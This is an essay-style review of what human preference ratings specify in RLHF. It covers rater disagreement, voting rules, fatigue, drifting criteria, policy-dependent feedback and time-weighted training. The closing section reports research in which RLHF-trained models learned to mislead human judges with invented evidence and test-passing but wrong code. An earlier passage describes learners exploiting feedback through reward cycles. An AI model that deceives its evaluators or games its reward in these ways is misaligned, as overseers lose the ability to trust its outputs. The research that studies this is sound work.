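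The most direct way to find out is to read the disputed cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with the excluded verdicts restored. On 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers ran to 356 and 53 words. It is hard to call a preference for either answer a mistake. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of each sample. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample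 and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. These percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

Changing the question can also reveal why raters disagree. Raters in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. So some of the original disagreement was probably about how to weigh safety against helpfulness, which is a difference in values.

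Discussion had a larger effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, though colleagues who discuss a case may also defer to one another.

If disagreement depends on who the raters are, it is unlikely to be random error. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on the subject and report that people's moral values affect what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed because they judged answers by different professional frameworks. Their disagreements did not follow demographic lines.

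A family of statistical models that goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979 estimates a hidden true label for each item along with each rater's error rate. Xu and Jurgens point out that such a model assumes there is one true label, so it treats all dissent as unreliability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does separate errors, which it defines as logically inconsistent labels, from real disagreement. But its example of real disagreement is two raters who prefer the same answer and differ only about how bad the other answer is.

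Some verdicts fit neither category. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that a rater with no preference may still give a response, which is neither a mistake about the rater's opinion nor an expression of it.

### Pooled verdicts as an election

Most teams fit one reward model to all raters' verdicts without including the rater's identity as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

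When a reward model fits the raters' comparisons as well as possible, the number of wins it predicts for each answer equals the number that answer had. Otherwise, raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit. So if every pair of answers is compared equally often, an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models follow this rule only approximately.

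Borda count can go against the majority. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Sixty of them rank A over B over C, and forty rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

If all pairs are compared equally often, B gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. B leads because all the raters prefer it to C. B's score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model in effect predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the starting model's odds of B over A by about 21.

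Now suppose the same raters, with the same opinions, make 80% of their comparisons between A and B and split the rest evenly between the other two pairs. The reward model then puts A ahead by about 0.29. The order switches when comparisons between A and B make up half of the total.

The training objective depends on which pairs the raters saw as well as on their opinions, and teams may not think of choosing pairs as a decision about values. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the researchers had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and chose "what seemed best at the time".

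Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this dependence also affects DPO and that more data doesn't remove it. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, and calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions, about one in five, and the top option for 136. Most rankings were stable, but one in five is a large share to depend on a mix that engineers may choose for convenience.

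### How strongly raters care

A defender of pooling could say that we want the answer with the highest average benefit, and that Borda count is a good enough guide to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average benefit rank answers in the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The two rankings can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority.

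Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and could tell them about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 students in 100 find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, and 20 find it very useful, worth +10. The average is +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grants. If the information were worth only +1 to those 20, the students would still split 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants, but the average would be −0.6, so the chatbot should not mention them.

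So no method can always recover the average from comparisons like these, no matter how many there are. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for anonymous verdicts from raters who choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Teams may also discard information about how strong preferences are. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

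### Choosing a voting rule openly

If pooling ratings is already a form of voting, designers could choose the voting rule deliberately. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert cites a 2024 position paper he co-wrote that urges developers to draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes work that treats pooling as a normative choice rather than a neutral technical step.

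In the example with 100 raters, majority rule would choose A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But majority rule can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one rater ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so majority rule can't always meet the requirement of one score per behaviour.

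Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Borda count violates the second condition. If we remove C from the example, A beats B, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

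*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds a limit from the 1970s, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule involves no chance, has no dictator and lets any of three or more options win, some voters will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. In the example, 21 of the 60 raters who favour A could put it on top by falsely ranking C above B. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to misreport, but users with strong views about a chatbot's politics might do so.

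Choosing a rule can still be worthwhile despite these theorems, since countries hold elections under imperfect rules all the time. A more practical difficulty is that an election needs a list of candidates, and a language model can write an almost unlimited number of answers. Someone has to decide which answers go on the ballot, and under Borda count that decision can change the winner.

### Separate models for separate raters

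A team could instead model each rater, or each type of rater, separately, but anonymous verdicts are not enough for this. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that infinitely many mixtures of opinion can produce the same share of votes on every pair. For example, if half of the raters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, even though everyone's second choice is now A instead of B.

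Developers can avoid the problem by recording who gave each verdict, though *Whose Gold?* notes that few datasets with several raters per pair keep this information. Shirali and colleagues found that if the goal is the average reward across types of rater, just knowing which verdicts came from the same person allows a better approximation than standard DPO.

If every type of rater judges every pair, a direct method like DPO can find the best policy, given enough data, by learning only from the pairs on which all types agree. This works because each type's odds of preferring A to B are e raised to that type's score gap, and multiplying the odds adds up the gaps:

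P(all prefer A) / P(all prefer B) = e^(gap₁ + gap₂ + gap₃ + …)

The sum in the exponent is the average gap times the number of types. Unanimous verdicts therefore contain the information the method needs.

However, the method may discard most of the data. If there were ten types and each was evenly split on a pair, all ten would agree only about once in 500 times. Shirali and colleagues asked whether some other direct loss could use the rest. They proved that, with more than three types, any loss of the kind they consider that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. So knowing the raters' types does not always solve the problem for direct methods. A team can avoid this limit by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more computing and storage.

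The designers must also choose the types. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics, the obvious choice, do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, and Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Averaging is also a problem because it needs a common unit. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a large score gap means that a rater chooses consistently. A rater who mildly but reliably prefers short answers could therefore count for more than one who cares strongly but chooses less consistently.

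### Distributions of rewards and juries

Another way to preserve disagreement is to have the reward model give a range of scores. Standard reward models handle disputed answers badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these models gave about as large a score gap to pairs that raters disagreed on as to pairs they agreed on, even when the models were trained on every individual verdict. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' scores match human ratings less closely where people disagree.

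A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer can be better at identifying pairs that raters dispute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such a model scored 0.615 at this task in MultiPref, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same verdicts scored 0.438, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The mean-and-variance model was also slightly better at predicting which answer a rater would choose.

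Siththaranjan and colleagues applied a similar idea to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness verdicts. An ordinary reward model fitted to both kinds of verdict scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts written to trick chatbots. They then fitted a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that distribution, which lowered the rank of answers that some raters would strongly reject. This reduced the figure to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The result is useful, but the cautious score is again a single number, and the designers chose how cautious to make it.

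Halpern and colleagues want to preserve the split between raters. They call a set of weighted reward functions "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. In the example with 100 raters, two functions are enough, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every vote share known, unless P = NP. An approximately calibrated set is much smaller than the population of raters. To keep the average squared error below ε, the number of functions needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are.

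A calibrated set also doesn't specify what the system should do. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or merging them into one, letting each user choose a policy, or picking a policy at random according to the weights. In the example, a user might see both A and B, get whichever suits them, or get A six times in ten. Each option is a different objective for the finished system, and the vote shares don't determine which one to use.

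Jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that Xu and Jurgens describe, makes the choice of people explicit. A model predicts how each rater would vote, using the text and information about the rater, including demographics. Developers then choose a jury and use its predicted votes. With ten jurors in the same proportions as the 100 raters, A would beat B by six votes to four, and replacing two of A's supporters with two of B's would reverse the result. The predicted votes are also counterfactual verdicts, so they are only as good as the model's guesses about people who never saw the answer. If the developers handpick the jury, it also lacks the random selection that Coyne's authority role requires.

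### Who chooses the rule

A voting rule can restore a single specification, at least in form. Once designers fix the raters, their weights, the answers on the ballot and a rule that always produces scores, each of those answers has one score.

But the designers can't learn from the verdicts which rule to use, because the raters compared answers and not voting rules. The designers could also ask the raters to vote on the rules, but would then need a rule for counting those votes. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average reward, accept that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

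This counts against saying that the raters supplied a specification. If 60 raters put A first and the system learns to prefer B, that is partly because of a rule that none of them chose and that the designers may not have known they were using. There could still be a specification, since a programmer chose CoinRun's reward too.

The choice of rule or raters may sometimes make little practical difference. *Whose Gold?* found that crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual pairs in MultiPref but ranked the dataset's six models identically. This is reassuring for a team that only wants to know which model is best, but less so for training, because the reward model learns from the individual pairs.

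All these voting schemes also assume that each rater's preferences are stable, but when *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested ten people after three days, they preferred the same answer as before in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

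## What do ratings specify when raters tire or their standards move?

A rater who reverses a verdict after three days may still have a stable preference. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of choosing answer A over answer B in any comparison. Two independent comparisons will then agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, the same agreement rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports. The 80% chance stays the same throughout, so these reversals are noise around a fixed objective.

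Raters could also produce the same 68% by changing their minds over the three days, and then the objective would have changed. To tell which happened, we need to know why their verdicts changed. A rater may be tired, may have reconsidered what makes an answer good, or may be comparing the answer with something different from before.

### The same question asked twice

The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were more consistent when they felt strongly. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time if they had first called an answer "much better", compared with 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". Some of the raters who changed their verdicts may have moved only to "about the same", which the scale also allowed. The researchers responded by fitting and testing their reward model on strong preferences alone, which left 291 of the 673 verdicts that favoured one answer. This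 gives a cleaner signal, but slight preferences then have no influence on the reward model.

Other tasks produce steadier judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of paired answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point.

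When a rater's verdicts change on repeated items, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number, since a new standard should push verdicts one way. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise.

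The second annotator switched to "annoying" twice and never away from it, too few changes to show anything. But this annotator called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The examples came in random order, so the second batch was probably no more annoying than the first. A rater's standard could therefore change from one day to the next even if a team found no drift within any session.

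### Tired raters

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot.

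The evidence for fatigue is weaker than it looks. Raters sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, but labelling tweets at random in the dataset's overall proportions would produce an average run of about 1.6.

Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework made the students spread out the later batches. If so, the effect of the delay is hard to separate from the effect of being late in the project. The students also labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they may have been working side by side.

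Even if the students were tired, we can't tell from the drop in agreement whether they made more random mistakes or their standards drifted apart. These affect a reward model differently.

Suppose A is better than B, but fresh raters pick B 10% of the time. A reward model that fits their verdicts exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. If tired raters pick B 30% of the time, the gap shrinks to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

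Suppose B is the longer answer, and tired raters favour longer answers, which look more thorough. If tired raters choose B 70% of the time, the gap becomes ln(3/7), or −0.85, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts ranks B first. If the data mixes fresh and tired verdicts, A ranks first only if tired raters supply less than two thirds of the verdicts.

Random slips can also reverse a ranking if they affect one quality more than another. Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equal, fresh raters choose the more accurate one 90% of the time and the more polite one 80% of the time. In log-odds, accuracy is then worth 2.20 and politeness 1.39. If the reward model adds the two, an accurate but curt answer scores 0.81 higher than a polite but inaccurate one. If tired raters still prefer accuracy but mistakenly choose the less accurate answer 30% of the time, and judge tone as well as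 before, accuracy is worth only 0.85 and the polite answer scores 0.54 higher.

This seems a realistic risk, because raters can notice a rude tone on a quick reading, while checking facts takes effort. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read two candidate answers before choosing one. Raters reread an answer in about half of the comparisons, and agreement was higher when they did. Agreement was lower when reading times were long, perhaps because hard pairs take longer. The study was not about fatigue, but a tired rater might skip rereading.

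Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general account of when such effects average out. Standard methods assume a "stable target", meaning a fixed probability that people prefer one answer to another, and treat each verdict as a noisy sample of it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the probability depend on the rater's state instead. In their simplest model, the share of verdicts in favour of an answer is

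p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the share under normal conditions, f is the fraction of verdicts that raters give in an altered state, and δ is how far that state moves the share. If the effect is as likely to be positive as negative, it averages out over many verdicts. If it usually has the same sign, collecting more verdicts doesn't remove it.

In one of their examples, strained raters give a fifth of the verdicts and choose one answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. This shifts an even overall split to 53 to 47, a reward gap of about 0.12. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the starting model's odds of that answer by about 3.3.

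Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters give one verdict each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts within a group, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the average shift unchanged but makes any estimate of it much less certain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis. They predict that strained raters would favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially when a user is in distress. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. A team could test the prediction by checking whether each rater's verdicts drift over a session, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

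Most designers would call a tired rater's verdict a mistake, whether the error was random or biased, because they did not hire raters to learn what tired people prefer. It is reasonable to treat fatigue as a fault in how the team measures the objective rather than a change in the objective, provided the designers have chosen the rested rater as the standard. A reward model fitted to all the verdicts, however, gives tired raters influence in proportion to their share of the data.

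### Criteria that form during grading

Designers can deal with fatigue by asking a rested rater to judge the case again. But when a rater has reconsidered, it is unclear which of their two verdicts the designers should use.

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced developers check the output of a language model. For most of them, the model's task was to pick out named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The developers graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen used those grades to choose automatic checks for each of their criteria.

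The developers had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they went, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Sometimes they saw a new kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two developers began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

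Suppose an output lists ten entities, nine of them proper nouns, and a developer would fail it early in the session but pass it later. If a team pools the two grades to train a reward model, the model will score the output as borderline, although the developer had a clear verdict under each rule.

One of these developers twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. This keeps the data consistent, but the grade no longer reflects what the developer thinks. A team might encourage the practice if it wants a fixed objective, but would try to stop it if it wants to know what people think of the outputs.

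The study was small and each session lasted about an hour, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because the developers were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. A new model or prompt would produce different outputs and could lead developers to change their criteria again. The researchers compare this to courts, where judges keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

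This finding complicates any attempt to settle raters' disagreements by asking the designers, because the participants were much more like designers than hired raters. In Coyne's extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement, but this study suggests that designers may not have worked out that judgement until they have graded some outputs themselves.

Later studies suggest that much of the drift in raters' standards comes from filling gaps in their criteria. With Attune, a scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), users sometimes added criteria after reading individual cases and seldom deleted any. One user had a criterion for blood loss and added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for a child. This user's objective seems not to have changed, since they would surely have agreed beforehand that age mattered. In *iRULER* (2026), people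 who applied their own rubrics to real pieces of writing found logical flaws in the rubrics and made the descriptions of each level more precise.

But people can also take criteria from the outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), dietitians, mathematics educators and ordinary users wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers before and after reading some. Before reading, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Their criteria about personalising the advice fell from 2.2 to 1.0, and those about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

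The study raises the question of how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting to the quirks of the examples at hand. One dietitian added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them, applying existing knowledge to a case they had not anticipated. But when an expert asks for bulleted lists after reading an answer that has them, the preference may come from the answer. The study recommends recording experts' criteria before they see any output, then having them return to look for errors and omissions.

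To test whether the early or late criteria are the objective, we can ask whether the rater now regards the earlier verdict as a mistake. The user who added age would probably say they had overlooked it, so the later criterion better states what they wanted all along. The developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule are a harder case, because they may have realised the rule was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't meet it. If a better model had met the rule every time, they might never have relaxed it.

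A team can ask everyone to regrade the early outputs under the final criteria, as Shankar and colleagues suggest. This gives the whole dataset one standard, but the team still has to decide when the criteria are final. Some training methods avoid that decision by never finalising the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that derives new criteria from comparisons between answers while the policy is still learning. Some of them penalise tricks such as listing far too many details. The new criteria may well be improvements, but a policy trained this way isn't scored against the same rubric throughout.

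### The virtual dog

A rater who is rested and certain about what they want can still give the same behaviour different scores. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The participants trained a virtual dog on a grid to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

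After every step the dog took, participants moved a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The dog made three trips from the same starting square. Participants were supposedly training it, but the researchers had programmed every step in advance.

On the first two trips, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the responses to the first step of that trip, which was the same for everyone:

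| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it if the dog had been alright or good. Responses for the bad dog differed clearly from those for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Responses varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of over 20 points.

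Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could have caused that. Fatigue can't explain this result, because every group had watched the same number of trips. The trainers are also unlikely to have reconsidered their standards, since everyone had the same instructions and saw the same examples at the start. The groups differed in the behaviour they had come to expect from their dog.

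### Feedback as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe the advantage as the relative gain from an action compared with the average action in that situation. The formula is

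A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start.

Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. For a bad dog, starting the detour has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6. For an alright dog the advantage is 6 − 6 = 0, and for a good dog it is 6 − 10 = −4. The values of the three routes stay the same, but the feedback changes because each dog starts from a different baseline.

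The experiment only partly supports this account. The account explains why people praised the bad dog's improvement and punished the good dog's lapse. But an alright dog that takes the alright route has an advantage of zero, and people gave it a mean of −18.3, the lowest of the three. Participants may have been punishing the dog for failing to learn after two rounds of training, or comparing it with the good dog they had seen in the examples. The data show that the baseline moves, but not that it exactly matches the dog's current behaviour.

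How feedback is interpreted matters when an algorithm learns from it. If feedback is a fixed reward, the algorithm should collect as much of it as possible. The same detour earned praise for a dog that had been bad and punishment for a dog that had always taken it. If the praise for improving outweighs the punishment for relapsing, the algorithm's best strategy is to relapse and improve repeatedly. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found such "positive reward cycles" when they treated human feedback as reward.

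An older algorithm, TAMER, avoids some of this by choosing the action with the highest predicted feedback, without planning for later feedback. But it still assumes that an action should get the same feedback whatever the learner's current behaviour. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats feedback as an advantage. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and stronger feedback produces a larger change.

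Researchers compared TAMER and COACH, two methods for learning from human feedback, on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one small reward. Under TAMER, the robot then moved forward, because the small reward had lowered the estimated value of staying still below that of moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

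COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to use COACH's strengths, so this is more a demonstration than a fair test.

If the advantage account is right, the trainer's values stay fixed, and each rating measures how much better or worse an action is than a baseline that changes as the learner improves. The moving baseline is then neither noise nor a change of objective. The feedback still can't serve as the specification, because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. A perfect learner and a very poor one would therefore receive the same average feedback. To recover the fixed values, the designers would need to know what each rater was comparing the behaviour with at the time.

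Ordinary RLHF is partly protected from this problem because raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. In the example, the difference between the detour and the shortest route is (6 − V) − (10 − V) = −4 for any baseline V. Ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up or a score out of five, don't have this protection.

Comparing two answers cancels out a shift in the rater's baseline only if the shift changes both scores by the same amount. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and one noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower scores. If that lowered every score equally, comparisons between texts would not change. But a rater who has just read ten rambling answers may also care more about brevity than usual, and that could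 change which of the next two answers they prefer.

### What each repair decides

Designers can fix the objective by naming a panel, a date and a set of conditions. For example, the standard could be how 40 particular raters would have judged an answer in March, within the first hour of a shift. This excludes fatigue and later changes of mind, and it corresponds to a fixed reward process in Carlsmith's terms. But the raters' oversights in March then count as much as their considered opinions. If a rater notices in April that age matters when a patient loses blood, answers must still be judged by the March standard, which leaves age out.

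A team can average ratings over time instead of choosing one date whose standards count. It can spread each rater's work over different days and shuffle the order, so that a mood or a run of odd examples doesn't affect one kind of answer more than another. The objective is then the average of what raters prefer in all the states they were in, weighted by how often they were in each. If raters were tired when they gave a fifth of the verdicts, the preferences they had while tired get a fifth of the weight. Teams pool verdicts in the same way when raters disagree, but here they also pool the same rater's verdicts from different times.

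Other methods assume that preferences will keep moving and try to follow them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard preference training treats old and new verdicts alike, so a real change of preference looks like label noise. They adapt DPO by letting the reward depend on time and multiplying each verdict's contribution to the loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

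where T is the present, t is when the rater gave the verdict, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a verdict loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. A hundred steps of data then carry about as much total weight as 20 fresh ones.

Son and colleagues tested the adapted method on simulated drift. In one test, preferences on global issues shifted gradually from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The adapted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When preferences changed suddenly and recently, it sometimes beat them by as much as 20 percentage points. It performed as well as standard DPO when preferences didn't change.

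In all of these tests, the researchers defined the latest preferences as correct. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important, and they mention that the method could target another date by discounting verdicts given before and after it. That flexibility is useful, but designers have to choose the date without guidance from the method. If raters were freshest at the beginning of a project and exhausted at the end, the usual setting would give the most weight to the verdicts they gave when exhausted.

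Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, object that discounting everything by age forgets too much. A user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares about accuracy. Their system uses a small reward model to choose which language model's answer each user sees. When the reward model predicts a user's rating less accurately than usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence about answers with similar features and leaves the rest unchanged. On a dataset of 1,500 users with simulated changes of preference, it beat methods that forget uniformly by 3 to 10 points.

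The system can respond to a shift after a single interaction, but one bad prediction can also come from a careless click. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy rely on later ratings to correct the system if it wrongly lowered its confidence in its predictions. In effect, they treat an unexpected rating as a possible change of preference until more evidence arrives, whereas standard training treats it as noise. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a fixed scorer gives stable training but may go out of date, while one that adapts may become unstable.

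*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that doesn't need retraining when preferences change. The model infers the current reward from a set of example verdicts and how long people took to reach them, so whoever selects the examples also selects the objective.

These methods mostly treat changes in raters' preferences as having outside causes. Son and colleagues mention new information, a different population of raters and cultural trends. But the developers in the proper-noun case relaxed their rule after reading what the model had written.

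## Is there still an objective when the system being trained influences its raters?

The developers who relaxed their proper-noun rule did so after reading a model's outputs, although nobody had trained the model to change their minds. Training on ratings creates pressure to change raters' minds, because it makes any answer that earns a better rating more likely, whatever the reason for the rating. A policy that influences its raters may therefore fail the last of the five tests, which requires that what a rule scores not alter the rule.

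A policy can win better ratings without improving if it misleads raters about the facts or changes what they want. To tell these apart, we can imagine giving the rater all the relevant facts. A misled rater would change the rating, but a rater whose wants had changed would keep it.

### Answers that persuade without being right

The best evidence of models misleading people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem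 and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then had people judge whether outputs from before and after this training were correct, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

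| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs judged correct before training | Wrong outputs judged correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues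 rewarded real correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

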